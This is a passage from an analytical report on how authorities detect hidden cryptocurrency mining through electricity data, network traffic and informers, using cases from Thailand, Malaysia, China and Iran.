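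These figures are plausible. At Thai Examiner's price of about 4 baht per kilowatt-hour, 22 million baht buys 5.5 million kWh, an average of 3.8 kW for each of 2,000 machines. That is slightly more than the example machine's 3.3 kW, as expected, because fans and other equipment also use power. The bills the warehouses actually paid would have covered one to three machines.

The estimated theft of 280 million baht is also consistent with when the theft began. Matichon's *เหมืองบิตคอยน์ 2 พันเครื่อง โยงทุนจีนเทา-จนท.รัฐ ใช้ไฟเดือน 22 ล้าน จ่ายจริงหมื่นเดียว* (2026) reported that the DSI official in charge of technology crime said it started in April 2025 at one site and September 2025 at the other. The theft would then have lasted about 15 months at the first site and 10 at the second. If the sites were about the same size, the unpaid bills would come to roughly 275 million baht.

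Together the warehouses drew about 7 megawatts. Lines at this voltage typically carry something like ten megawatts, so each site must have used a substantial part of its line's capacity. A monthly feeder balance should have shown the loss within weeks, yet the theft continued for most of a year at one site and longer at the other. Matichon quotes the same official as saying that the theft was difficult to check because it had left no traces. Either PEA did not compare the supply with the meters closely enough, or someone saw the difference and did not act on it.

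Officials also gave two accounts of how the case began. The unusual readings came from PEA, but the DSI official said the operation followed leads going back to 2022 and five earlier rounds of arrests, with three weeks of investigation before the raids. Both accounts can be true, since engineers look more carefully at an area once detectives suspect someone there. Nobody can therefore credit the whole result to electricity data.

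Some of the suspected miners had help from people who could see that data. In another Thai case, the DSI seized 3,642 machines, and investigators accused three serving PEA officials and one retired official of supplying miners with electricity and transformers and watching the power loads to help them avoid detection. The Thaiger's *DSI uncovers 4 PEA officials linked to illegal crypto mining* reported monthly payments to the officials of between 100,000 and more than 400,000 baht. After Silent Volt, the DSI's director-general acknowledged that some of his department's staff had also helped miners, according to MGR Online's *DSIทลายเครือข่ายขุดบิตคอยน์* (2026).

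A large mine can easily afford such payments. Even 400,000 baht a month is less than 2% of the 22 million baht that the Samut Sakhon warehouses should have paid. Smaller mines can offer less, so this kind of corruption mainly hinders enforcement against big sites. A power company could reduce the risk by having people outside the local office calculate the feeder balance.

Silent Volt was one of a series of operations against electricity theft. RYT9's *DSI ทลายเครือข่ายทุนเทาจีน โยงเหมืองคริปโทฯ เถื่อน-ฟอกเงินข้ามชาติ* (2026) reports that in 2025 the DSI broke up three networks, seized over 6,390 machines and found that PEA had lost more than 953 million baht. MGR Online reports that the director-general put the cumulative total at over 10,000 machines and 4 billion baht by July 2026. The investigators' main charge after Silent Volt was theft at night by two or more people acting together.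 Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul also ordered the Customs Department to find out how the machines had entered the country and what the importers had declared.

### Malaysia's 3,049 raids

The Malaysian campaign involved many more sites than the Thai one, and much smaller ones. Deputy Home Minister Shamsul Anuar Nasarah gave parliament the totals in July 2026. Between 2022 and May 2026 the authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids and arrested 629 people, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). The exact numbers of machines and raids come from that second-hand account. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026), which reports the minister's statement, and Lowyat.NET's *Deputy Home Minister* (2026) both confirm the arrests and the rounded number of machines.

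The average raid yielded about 25 machines, which would draw roughly 80 kW. That is much more than a home uses but well within the range of a workshop or small factory. The police arrested one person for every five raids. Even if each arrest came from a different raid, the police seized machines without arresting anyone in about four out of five raids.

Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), the utility that supplies peninsular Malaysia, found far more sites than the police raided. In November 2025 Energy Minister Fadillah Yusof told parliament that since 2020 TNB had found 13,827 premises where miners stole electricity, and put the losses at 4.57 billion ringgit over five years. The police and TNB totals cover different periods and may count different things, so the difference between them is not the number of sites that escaped a raid. Both totals still suggest there were many small sites. ChinaTechNews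 cites TNB data in which detected cases rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024. That increase could reflect more theft, better detection or both.

Recent raids fit this pattern. On 31 December 2025 police in the northern state of Perlis seized 259 machines from seven premises after residents reported disruptions to their power supply. Bernama's *Police Bust Illegal Bitcoin Mining, Seize Equipment Worth Nearly RM1 Mln* (2026) attributes the disruptions to excessive electricity use, so the residents' reports pointed to excess load as a feeder balance would, but less precisely. In July 2026 police in Perak seized 75 machines in Teluk Intan. Two days later, The Star's *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft* (2026) reported the seizure of another 62 from two sites in Bandar Seri Iskandar.

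The losses that officials report for such raids vary widely. In Perlis, TNB estimated that the thieves had taken electricity worth 15.55 million ringgit, or about 60,000 ringgit per machine. In Bandar Seri Iskandar, the figure was less than 1,000 ringgit per machine. Assuming electricity costs half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the example machine uses about 1,200 ringgit's worth a month. At that rate, the machines in Perlis would have needed more than four years to use the estimated amount, and those in Bandar Seri Iskandar less than a month.

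Both estimates may be right, but they depend heavily on when the theft began. The utility can count the machines and measure what they draw, but if the meter was bypassed completely, it has no readings to show when they started. National totals add up thousands of such estimates. In May 2026 a deputy energy minister put the annual loss at 700 million ringgit, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026). That is about a quarter below the annual average of 914 million from the earlier five-year total, but the figures are too uncertain to show that theft had fallen.

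Malaysia's government has said that it was not pursuing mining itself. Shamsul told parliament that mining is illegal when miners use unauthorised connections or altered meters, disrupt the supply or lack a required licence. Malay Mail's *Police seize 75 bitcoin mining machines in Teluk Intan power theft raid* (2026) reported that the police opened their case there under the Electricity Supply Act and a section of the Penal Code on damage to property. A miner who has any required licence and pays for his electricity would not appear in any of these totals. They are therefore evidence that a state can find thousands of small sites where people steal power, but not that it could find as many paying miners.

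### Where electricity data fails

Single machines are difficult to find even when their owners steal the power. One machine wired around the meter uses about 2,400 kWh a month. That is 0.24% of the electricity on the example line, and no engineer can estimate technical losses that precisely. At the transformer with 80 homes, it would be about 6.5% of the supply, roughly as much as the expected losses. Engineers might notice it there if the readings were good, but they would be less likely to act on it while larger unexplained losses elsewhere awaited inspection.

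A miner who pays for electricity inside a factory is hard to find for a different reason, since the surrounding load hides his machines. Miners can be hidden in the same way in cold stores, telephone exchanges and ordinary data centres, which all run day and night. Their load factors are already high, so a supplier who searched for steady consumption would flag all of them and then have to find out what each customer was doing. This difficulty makes Shanghai's no-mining pledge for data-centre operators easier to understand.

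Mines that use power from outside the grid do not appear in either search. When a small dam supplies a mine directly, that electricity never enters the company's line, so it produces neither a customer reading nor an unexplained remainder. Inspectors could compare the dam's expected output with what it sells to the grid, but a dry season or a broken turbine would also lower its sales.

Miners are also less tied to a location than most heavy users of electricity, and their machines are portable, so they may move before either method catches them. A company that reads meters monthly may not have a suspicious reading until a mine has been running for several weeks, and the inspection may come months later. TNB responded by building a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises, which lets it follow people from one address to another. Malaysian officials have also asked landlords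 to watch their tenants, since mining has been found in residential areas as well as business premises.

Miners can also hide in empty buildings. DW reported that in March 2025 Thailand's Central Investigation Bureau seized dozens of machines from abandoned houses near Bangkok, where the electricity theft had cost the state utility an estimated $327,000. An abandoned house may have no active customer account, so a search for unusual customers could miss it. The feeder balance would still show the missing power, but finding the miners would require checking buildings that were supposed to be disconnected.

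These methods are much less useful in a country without smart meters. The power company can still notice very high bills and compare monthly totals, but it cannot calculate load factors or see when a loss begins. It also has trouble comparing the supply to a line with customers' readings if meter readers visit different streets on different days. In November 2025 TNB was still installing smart meters, which Fadillah said would allow real-time monitoring and quick detection of tampering. A better customer meter would not have helped with a complete bypass like the one in Thailand, because the electricity never reached the meter.

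### What household readings reveal

The detailed readings that help to find a mine also show how people live. Someone at the power company could often tell from a home's half-hourly consumption when the occupants get up and leave for work, and whether they are on holiday. Ibrahem, Nabil and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection with Dynamic Billing and Load Monitoring*, object to existing theft-detection models for this reason. In the example with a million customers, the company would examine the habits of 1,999 innocent customers for every miner, and about 10,000 innocent customers in total could then expect a visit from an inspector.

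Once a company collects such readings, it can use them to detect other activities. The cannabis study used ordinary household data to search for a different offence, and the charging-point study used readings to check whether customers were using electricity for the purpose they had registered. A government that introduces detailed monitoring to enforce a mining ban would need separate rules to prevent such uses.

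Ibrahem and colleagues propose a technical remedy in which each meter encrypts its readings. The electricity company can calculate the bill, the total load and the output of a theft-detection model without seeing the readings. The scheme uses functional encryption, which lets someone with the right key learn the result of one particular calculation on encrypted data and nothing else. This would protect the daily routines of people whom the model does not flag. A household flagged by mistake still faces an inspection, which reveals more about it than meter readings do.

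A company can also collect less data. For the feeder balance it needs only each customer's total over the same period, which reveals little about anyone's daily routine. It could check all its transformers this way and examine detailed readings only from buildings served by the ones that don't balance, which in the example would be 80 homes instead of a million. Checking transformers first helps find theft but doesn't help enforce a ban on mining, because a miner who pays for his electricity doesn't cause an imbalance. To find him from electricity data, the company would have to examine the detailed readings of customers it has no particular reason to suspect.

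## Finding hidden miners from network traffic, tip-offs and inspections

A miner who pays for his electricity and keeps ten machines in a factory is hard for the power company to detect. But his machines must still exchange messages with a mining pool through his internet provider. In 2021 the Chinese provinces of Jiangsu and Zhejiang each found more than 4,500 IP addresses whose users appeared to be mining. Inspectors then had to find the machines and work out who, if anyone, was mining deliberately.

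### What pool traffic looks like

Most mining pools use Stratum, a protocol that fixes the form and order of the messages between the pool and the mining program. The program subscribes to the pool and logs in, the pool sends it a task, and the program returns partial results for as long as the machine runs. *Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol* (Recabarren and Carbunar, 2017) pointed out that Stratum had no encryption, so anyone who carried the messages could read them.

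A provider can recognise this exchange most simply by comparing each connection's destination with a list of known pools. If the pool is not on the list, the provider can search for the fixed phrases in Stratum's messages. Encryption hides the phrases, but the packets still have unusual sizes. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of mining packets were 105 to 110 bytes long, compared with less than 10% of ordinary packets.

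Traffic volume is a poor way to find miners because they send so little data. Jiangsu's communications regulator measured 136.77 megabits per second of mining-pool traffic from 4,502 IP addresses, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. That is about 30 kilobits per second for each address, a small fraction of what a video stream needs. Mining traffic is easier to recognize by its pattern, since it goes to the same destination at regular intervals, day and night.

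The timing of packets also gives some idea of a mine's size. At a given difficulty, a faster machine finds partial results more often and so sends more messages. Recabarren and Carbunar collected traffic from mining equipment in the United States and Venezuela and found they could predict a miner's earnings from packet timing alone. Inspectors could use such estimates to visit the largest sites first.

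### The sweeps in Jiangsu and Zhejiang

Jiangsu published its results in early October 2021. The Bitcoin and Ethereum miners were mostly in Suzhou, Xuzhou and Nanjing, according to Forkast's *China's Zhejiang province busts covert crypto mining operations*. About a fifth of the 4,502 addresses belonged to public institutions. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021), a Bloomberg report, put the miners' electricity use at 260,000 kWh a day, or 0.01% of the province's demand.

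This works out at 58 kWh a day for each address, less than one example machine uses. Together, the addresses drew about 11 megawatts, a third of what one hall with 10,000 such machines would need. The sweep therefore found little computing power, though it was spread across thousands of locations.

Most of the equipment was probably not modern Bitcoin machines. Forkast reports a total hashrate of just over 10 PH/s. The example machines could deliver that with 91 units, using less than 3% of the reported electricity. If both totals are right, most of the power went to much less efficient hardware or to mining other coins, often with GPUs. A combined hashrate for different coins means little, because each coin uses its own calculation.

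Zhejiang's search began in July 2021, when the provincial branch of the national internet emergency centre identified 4,699 mining addresses, 183 of which belonged to 78 state organisations. In September, four teams raided 20 of these organisations, chosen at random, and checked 36 addresses, according to Forkast, which cited an article by the Communist Party's discipline body. Officials seized 68 machines that were mining 12 currencies and punished 48 people, 21 of whom worked for state organisations or the Party.

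Zhejiang's own statement in October gave slightly different totals of 184 addresses at 77 organisations. According to CoinDesk's *China's Zhejiang Busts GPU Mining Operation in Public Facilities* (2021), it also reported 119 suspicious addresses at the 20 inspected organisations, not 36. The larger number may cover every address the organisations had used and the smaller one only those still active, but officials did not explain the difference.

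Tom's Hardware's *China Hunts Down Illicit Crypto Miners, Raids 20 Government Offices* describes one case at a vocational college in Wenzhou, where four machines with 32 graphics cards in total earned a temporary employee 2.4 ether, or about 43,000 yuan, in roughly four months. If each card drew 150 watts, the cards together used less than 5 kW. A college could easily add that much to its load without the electricity company noticing.

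### Why public institutions appear so often

When an employee or student mines on an institution's premises, the institution pays for the electricity. In Wenzhou, free electricity was probably only part of the attraction. At 150 watts a card and 0.7 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the power would have cost about 9,700 yuan, so the employee could have paid for it and kept more than three quarters of his income. The college also gave him space, an internet connection and a building full of other computers.

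The authorities also looked harder at public institutions. Zhejiang set out to find people mining with public resources, and its published inspections concerned the 4% of addresses that belonged to state organisations. Officials could easily enter these organisations' buildings and discipline their staff, while most workplace penalties would not have reached someone mining at home. CoinDesk reports that the inspection team included Party discipline inspectors, police, the communications regulator and internet officials.

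Institutions can also trace a connection to an individual user, whereas a household's internet provider usually knows only who pays for the connection. The Guangdong Society of Higher Education's network committee, in its guide *虚拟货币“挖矿”活动防治指南* (2022), tells universities to make users log in under their real names and to record who used which address. The committee also gave universities an updated list of pool addresses to block.

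Malware was another reason for the high numbers. *Detection and Practice of Cryptomining Behavior Based on Deep Packet Inspection* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that universities have many public IP addresses and many computers that staff and students maintain themselves. Criminals can infect these computers with mining programs and collect the coins. Officials in Zhejiang classified 34 state organisations as having mined deliberately and 32 as having infected computers.

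It is unclear how much of Jiangsu's hidden mining took place in public institutions. Jiangsu and Zhejiang found similar numbers of addresses, but the public share was 21% in Jiangsu and only 4% in Zhejiang, so they may have defined public institutions differently. Address counts also combine large mines, single graphics cards and infected office computers, so they don't measure the amount of mining. The same problem affects the security company Qihoo 360's national figure of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021, which Forkast reported.

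### What researchers measured

At the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, network monitoring found mining on too small a scale for electricity data to reveal. *Crypto-Hotwire* (Coutinho, Pires and colleagues, 2021) studied security notifications from January and February 2018, which came from software that inspected the contents of network traffic, from partner institutions and from the university's own users. It classified 144 notifications as mining, but there were only six or seven on most days, probably from the same three or so machines.

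After a notification, staff went to the suspect computer and checked its active connections, files, scheduled tasks and browsing history. In one case a user had left his mining pool login and password on the machine, which let investigators see when each session had started and stopped. On 24 January staff reinstalled some of the machines but did not remove the cause, so the notifications returned the next day.

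To estimate the costs, the researchers ran mining software on three ordinary types of desktop computer and measured a draw of only 21 to 40 watts. The mining computers also generated no more network traffic than other desktops. The study shows that a university can find very small miners this way, but Coutinho and colleagues could not calculate a detection rate because they did not know how many miners the university had in total. They also gave no false alarm rate.

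Liu and colleagues ran their detector on a live Chinese university network with about 50,000 simultaneous users. It compared connections with lists of mining pools and followed the sequence of Stratum messages. In 24 hours it identified 56,673 connections as mining. When staff followed up such detections, they found a mining program on the computer in less than 40% of cases.

Some of the other detections were correct, but the user had deleted the program before staff arrived, or a router hid which computer had made the connection. The number of connections is a poor guide to the number of miners, because the mining program kept trying to connect when the system blocked an infected computer. One computer looked up pool addresses 11 times in 14 minutes.

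The lists also caused mistakes. One contained the domain "hoo.com", and the system blocked every name with that ending, including a Yahoo address. Pools also change addresses, and an ordinary user may later receive one that a pool has given up. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend an expiry date for each entry.

CryptoCatch adds a second step to reduce such errors. Shi and colleagues first trained a classifier on encrypted traffic from miners of seven cryptocurrencies and on ordinary traffic from a public dataset. The classifier examines packets in groups of ten and looks for patterns in their size and timing. If a connection looks like mining, the system sends the destination server the kind of message a new miner would send. If the server replies in the format used by mining pools, it is almost certainly a pool.

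On data from the team that trained it, the classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.99, a measure that combines the share of miners found with the share of alerts that are correct. The researchers also captured six hours of campus traffic, which contained 28,074 encrypted connections, 150 of them from mining. On its more sensitive setting, the system found 132 of the 150, or 88%. Before the second step, it also flagged 3.85% of the harmless connections, about 1,075, so only about one alert in nine was correct. The second step removed all the false alarms.

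That result is encouraging, but 27,924 harmless connections are too few to establish a false-alarm rate for a whole country. Even if the true rate were one in 9,300, a test of this size would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. At that rate, a provider with 100 million encrypted connections a day would have more than 10,000 false alarms daily. Mining was also far more common on the campus, at one connection in 187, than a provider would expect among ordinary customers.

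Checking a whole country's traffic also requires speed. Shi and colleagues' system processed up to 4,000 connections a second on an ordinary server, which is enough for many campuses. *DeCrypto* (Plný, Hynek and Čejka, 2022) presents a detector for the much faster lines of a Czech national network with millions of users. It combines a classifier, domain names and message contents, because several weak signs together can be strong evidence. The paper reports an extremely low false-positive rate. The published data, *CESNET-MINER22* (2022), include about 1.1 million connection records for evaluation, far more than CryptoCatch's campus test.

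### Encryption and proxies

Encryption alone does not hide a miner, because his internet provider can still see the destination, length and timing of his packets. In a trial by Liu and colleagues, a university's detector blocked a miner who used standard encryption as well as one who used none.

A proxy, a server that passes messages on for someone else, is a bigger obstacle. The provider sees a connection to the proxy instead of the pool, so a list of pools no longer helps. CryptoCatch can still identify some proxies, because those designed for mining often answer like a pool. In a separate test, 147 of 149 pool and proxy addresses gave a recognisable reply. The other two required a valid key, and any pool could do the same.

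Detection becomes much harder if a miner sends all its traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a general-purpose server. Liu and colleagues' system failed when they tested this arrangement, and also when the miner used the university's other internet line, where they had not installed the system. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that tunnels and disguised traffic may defeat their classifier. They found that common mining programs offered encryption but no way to disguise traffic, since most miners had no reason to want one. A strictly enforced ban would give miners a reason to disguise their traffic.

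Mining pools can make hidden miners harder to find by obeying a ban. In October 2021 AntPool stopped accepting connections from mainland Chinese addresses and BTC.com began closing its services there, Forkast reported. Miners who stayed with such a pool had to appear to be outside mainland China, which also distorts maps of hashrate. Others could change pools. After Sparkpool, a large Ethereum pool in Hangzhou, announced its closure in September 2021, the hashrate of its rival F2Pool more than doubled in two weeks, according to The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies* (2021).

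Miners who hide their traffic still have machines that use electricity and hold records. Liu and colleagues took a private pool's address from the settings file of one mining computer, searched the network logs for it, and found two computers that had contacted it. Inspecting one site can therefore lead to others that no list would have revealed, if the machines share a pool or proxy.

### Neighbours, landlords and informers

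People can notice a mine without access to network or electricity data. A Bitcoin machine's fans are about as loud as a vacuum cleaner, and almost all the power the machine uses becomes heat. Ten machines give off as much heat as 16 two-kilowatt heaters. They can also overload a weak local line, so neighbours may see their lights dim. Complaints about power disruptions led police to the mines in Perlis, Malaysia.

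Neighbours' complaints are most useful for finding Bitcoin machines in residential areas, including operations too small for the electricity company to notice. Neighbours have much less reason to complain about graphics cards in an office or a college, or about a shed with no houses nearby. In a noisy factory, they may not be able to tell the fans from the other equipment.

Landlords know more than neighbours, especially if they pay the electricity bill and pass the cost on to the tenant. Malaysian officials have asked them to watch for mining, and Shanghai made data-centre operators responsible for checking their customers. But a landlord may prefer a tenant who pays a high rent and asks for little. He is more likely to report the mine if he could lose the building's power supply or face a penalty himself.

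Anyone can report a suspected mine to a public hotline. Inner Mongolia opened one in May 2021, when most of its mines were still large, and Iran has offered rewards to informers. Rewards attract mistaken and malicious reports as well as good ones, so they work best if officials can check a report with little effort before sending a team. Business disputes can also expose a mine, as one did when a Beijing court alerted the authorities in Sichuan.

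The smaller a mine is, the less likely someone inside is to report it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a mine has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 20 people know, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them reports it. If the owner divides the mine into ten sites, each known to two people, the chance for each site falls to about 10%, and the authorities would hear about one of the ten a year on average. One person with a machine in his own flat may have nobody to inform on him.

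### Combining the evidence

Each method covers some of the gaps left by the others:

| Source of evidence | Most useful for finding | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of pool addresses | Miners who connect directly to known pools | New pools, private pools and proxies |
| Message format | Unencrypted connections to unlisted pools | Encrypted connections |
| Packet patterns and test messages | Encrypted connections to pools that answer strangers | Tunnels and disguised traffic |
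| Neighbours | Loud machines and overloaded lines near homes | Quiet computers and isolated buildings |
| Landlords and hosts | Machines in rented space | Owners' own premises |
| Employees and partners | Larger sites that many people know about | Sites run by one person |

Network data would be especially useful for checking alerts from electricity data. In the earlier example, software searched a million electricity customers and flagged 475 miners and 9,995 innocent customers. Suppose the internet provider then checked those customers for pool traffic. If it found 88% of the miners, as CryptoCatch did on campus, and wrongly confirmed one innocent customer in a thousand, about 418 miners and ten innocent customers would remain. Ten teams could visit them all in nine working days, instead of the 210 needed to visit everyone the software flagged.

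Comparing electricity use with network traffic also helps to distinguish miners from victims of malware. Heavy, steady electricity use together with pool traffic suggests a deliberate mine, while pool traffic from a household with ordinary bills may well come from an infected computer. To make the comparison, officials must match internet accounts with electricity accounts, which may be in different names. They would also miss any of the 475 miners who hid their traffic in a tunnel.

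The Guangdong guide tells universities to trace each address first and establish whether a person or malware installed the mining program. Once they confirm that a computer was mining, they should disconnect it. If a person installed the program, the university should keep the machine as evidence and refer the case to discipline inspectors. If the computer was infected, the university should clean it and look for the weakness that let the malware in. Such penalties did not end the practice in China. Forkast reported that the Party's discipline body later complained that state employees were still mining with public resources despite the September ban.

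## Iran: licences, subsidised power and repeated seizures

In summer 2019 Iran legalised cryptocurrency mining as a licensed industry. It charged licensed miners roughly its export price for electricity, while power for homes, factories and public buildings remained far cheaper. Registered miners therefore paid much more than those who secretly used subsidised power. Officials have been seizing hidden machines ever since, and in December 2026 parliament was still working on the penalties.

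### What a licence required and cost

Bitcoin Magazine's *State Document Reveals Details of Iran's Cryptocurrency Mining Regulations* describes the industry ministry's nearly final rules of 2019. Miners needed two permits, each valid for 12 months. To get the permit to set up the business, they had to submit a business plan and estimates of investment and jobs. To get the operating permit, they had to declare the number, maker and power use of their machines. An official had to inspect the mine in person before renewing the operating permit. Mines had to be on industrial land and draw at least 30 kW.

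That minimum shut small miners out of the legal industry. Nine of the example machines draw 29.7 kW, so a mine needed at least ten to get a licence. Someone with one machine in a flat had to either stop mining or do it in secret.

The cabinet tied the miners' tariff to the average export price of electricity, which the energy ministry does not publish. Hamed Salehi, a cryptocurrency researcher, told Bitcoin Magazine that private estimates put that price at 5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Miners had been paying less than 2 cents for subsidised industrial power, and neighbouring countries offered 3.5 to 5 cents.

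The tariff that followed was 4,800 rials per kilowatt-hour for most of the year and 19,300 from June to September, according to The Block's *Over 1,000 crypto miners given licenses in Iran* (2020). Over 12 months that averages about 9,600 rials, or 8 cents at the exchange rate Salehi used. CoinGeek's *Crypto miners in Iran face new energy tariffs* reports the same average. The Block's dollar figures are nearly three times as high because it used an exchange rate with a much stronger rial.

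By summer 2020 the government had cut the tariff for registered miners by 47%, according to the Middle East Institute. On the same basis, the new tariff would be a little over four cents, close to what neighbouring countries charged but more than twice the old subsidised price.

Few licences led to working mines. Asia Times reported that the ministry had issued 1,000 of them, and 14 miners alone had asked for more than 300 MW. Yet *Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts* (Sykes, 2021) reports that the country had only 50 licensed mining centres in May 2021, which together used 209 MW. Many of the 1,000 licensees may have had the permit to set up a business but never obtained the one to operate it.

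Sykes also reported that 85% of Iranian mining was unlicensed. If that share refers to electricity, the licensed centres' 209 MW imply a total of about 1,400 MW. Salehi, who called the policy "a losing game", had warned in 2019 that the rules would drive legitimate miners underground and encourage people to run a handful of smuggled machines at home.

### The campaign from 2019 to 2026

Voell's *Iranian Authorities Close 1,620 Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining Farms* reported that the authorities had closed 1,620 illegal mines, with a combined demand of 250 MW, in the 18 months to January 2021. The average mine used 154 kW, about as much as 47 example machines. Officials also announced in January that they had seized 45,000 machines.

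The temporary ban of 26 May 2021 affected the miners who had registered. Officials knew where the 50 licensed centres were and could order them to stop, whereas hidden miners were already breaking the law. Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000* reports that licensed miners had to follow the summer and winter restrictions while illegal mining continued. A miner who had paid for a licence and fully obeyed both restrictions was idle for about 196 days in the 12 months from late May 2021.

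The seizures continued during the ban. Citing Tavanir, the state power company, Forkast's *Iran closes down more unauthorized crypto mining farms* reports a total of 5,380 sites and 216,758 machines. Soon afterwards, DigitalMoneyBox's *Iran Continues Crackdown on Illegal Crypto Mining, Seizes Hundreds of Mining Rigs* put the totals at 5,756 sites and 221,390 machines.

Inspectors seem to have been moving on to smaller mines. The first of these totals averages 40 machines a site, but the 376 sites added by the second averaged only 12. In spring 2025 officials in Alborz province, west of Tehran, closed 26 mines with 168 machines, an average of about 6.5 each. Miners may have split up their equipment to avoid attention, or inspectors may have found the large sites first.

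In February 2025 Tavanir said it had confiscated more than 240,000 machines that had used about 800 MW. It thought three times as many were still running, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025). The latest figures are in Odoğlu's *İran polisi* (August 2026), which reported that police had seized 7,556 machines and detained 733 people in four months.

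### Why the totals do not fit together

The 2021 and 2025 totals are hard to reconcile. If both count every machine seized since the campaign began, officials seized fewer than 20,000 between autumn 2021 and February 2025. But they found 9,404 in Tehran alone during part of 2022, according to DigitalMoneyBox's *9,404 Crypto Mining Devices Seized by Iranian Authorities Since March*. That would leave only about as many for the rest of the country over more than three years.

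Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* gives a different period, saying that Tavanir seized the 240,000 "in the past three years". If so, they would be in addition to most of the 2021 total, and Iran would have seized well over 400,000 machines since 2019. The rate from 2022 would be about 80,000 a year, more than three times the rate in the 2026 police figures. Power company staff may have seized machines that the police did not count, but nobody has published a series that would resolve the discrepancy.

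Some machines may also appear in the totals more than once, because seizing a machine reduces mining only temporarily if someone later buys it back. In 2021 the prosecutor-general's office barred officials from releasing confiscated machines until parliament decided what to do with unregistered mines, but the problem evidently continued. *وجود خلأ قانونی در مبارزه با استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز*, a report by the state broadcaster IRIB, cites a member of parliament who said that machines could return to illegal mining after officials handed them to the agency for state-held property, because the law provided no suitable way to deal with them.

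The estimates of how many machines are still running vary even more:

| Official figure | Machines | Power (MW) | Power per machine (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized, January 2021 | 45,000 | 95 | 2.1 |
| Seized, early 2025 | 240,000 | 800 | 3.3 |
| Still running, early 2025 | 700,000 | 2,000 | 2.9 |
| Still running, July 2025 | 900,000 | 2,400 | 2.7 |
| Still running, late 2025 | 427,000 | 1,400 | 3.3 |
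| Seized in four months, August 2026 | 7,556 | 27 | 3.6 |

Tavanir explained the basis for only one of the estimates of how many machines were running. National electricity demand dropped by 2,400 MW during an internet outage linked to the 2025 conflict with Israel. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025) reports that Tavanir attributed the drop to the shutdown of more than 900,000 illegal machines.

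The idea is sound, since a machine that cannot reach its pool has no work to do. But a war also closes offices and factories, and an outage idles other equipment that depends on the internet. The drop was only about 3% of peak demand, which a cooler day could produce. Licensed mines would have stopped too, while machines with a satellite connection would have kept running, so the estimate could be too high or too low. To separate these effects, Tavanir would need to compare demand hour by hour with similar days when the internet was working.

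The late 2025 figure came from Akbar Hasan Beklou, head of Tehran province's electricity distribution company. CoinGeek reports him as saying that Iran had more than 427,000 machines, 95% of them illegal, but gives no method. The machine count and the power estimate may not be independent, since either could have been calculated from the other using a typical 3.3 kW per machine. The count is less than half of Tavanir's July figure, and seizures at the rate police reported in 2026 would explain only a tiny part of the difference.

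CoinGeek cites an estimate by the analytics company Elliptic that Iran accounts for 4.5% of Bitcoin mining, but this figure is probably too old to confirm Beklou's 2025 count of 427,000 machines. Sykes reported an Elliptic estimate of about the same size in May 2021. Beklou's count implies a similar share. If all the machines performed like the example machine, they would deliver 47 EH/s, or 4.7% of a 1,000 EH/s network.

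### How inspectors found the sites

Iran has relied heavily on informers. Early rules offered them up to 20% of the damages recovered from a mine, and by July 2025 Tavanir was paying as much as 200 million tomans, or about $2,300. Deputy Energy Minister Mostafa Mashhadi said in June 2026 that the authorities routinely offered such rewards, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026).

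Paying informers a share of the damages gives them more reason to report large mines than small ones. If officials recovered the five-cent difference between a subsidised price of one cent per kilowatt-hour and an export price of six, an informer would receive at most $289 for one machine that had run for a year and $2,890 for ten. Someone who knew of a single machine in a relative's flat would have little to gain.

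Other mines were discovered because they disrupted the local electricity supply. In July 2025 the power company in Ahvaz, in the south-west, found 108 machines in an abandoned factory after residents complained about falling voltage. Mohammad Allahdad, a deputy director of Tavanir, told reporters that fire services had also traced several fires to mining machines. He said large industrial areas were especially difficult to search. Investigators there look for supposedly empty buildings with high electricity use and surveillance cameras.

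Police also seized 26 vehicles carrying mining equipment in the four months to August 2026. Filterwatch's *Cryptocurrency Mining Regulations* summarises a regulation of August 2022 that requires the industry ministry's permission to import or sell mining hardware. Smugglers still bring much of it in by boat or through unofficial border crossings. ILNA's *فروش ماینرهای قاچاق در محدوده بازار تهران* describes a raid on an electronics shop in Tehran's bazaar where police found 123 smuggled machines worth more than 6 billion tomans. At the July 2025 exchange rate, that is about $560 each, close to the price assumed for the example machine.

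### Mosques, schools and state-linked miners

Many of the 9,404 machines in Tehran were in public places that receive free or heavily subsidised electricity, such as schools and mosques. As in the Chinese colleges, someone else paid for the miner's power. The report does not say how many there were, or whether staff had installed the machines or rented out the space.

The evidence about state-linked mining is weaker. Salehi predicted in 2019 that the high tariff would "mostly eliminate major private players" in favour of state-linked ones, many of which still received subsidies. In June 2026 the United States sanctioned Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and accused it of processing hundreds of millions of dollars for the central bank and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces. The accusation is about payments and does not show that either body mines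 cryptocurrency.

If such mines exist, they would matter a great deal, because a powerful organisation with its own supply of cheap electricity could run a large site that local inspectors were unable or unwilling to enter. The seizure totals do not show whether this happens, because officials do not break them down by owner.

### How much of the shortage miners cause

Mining uses a small part of Iran's electricity, though officials often blame miners for blackouts. Peak demand exceeded 70,000 MW in July 2025. Beklou's 1,400 MW is 2% of that, and Tavanir's estimate of 2,000 MW is just under 3%.

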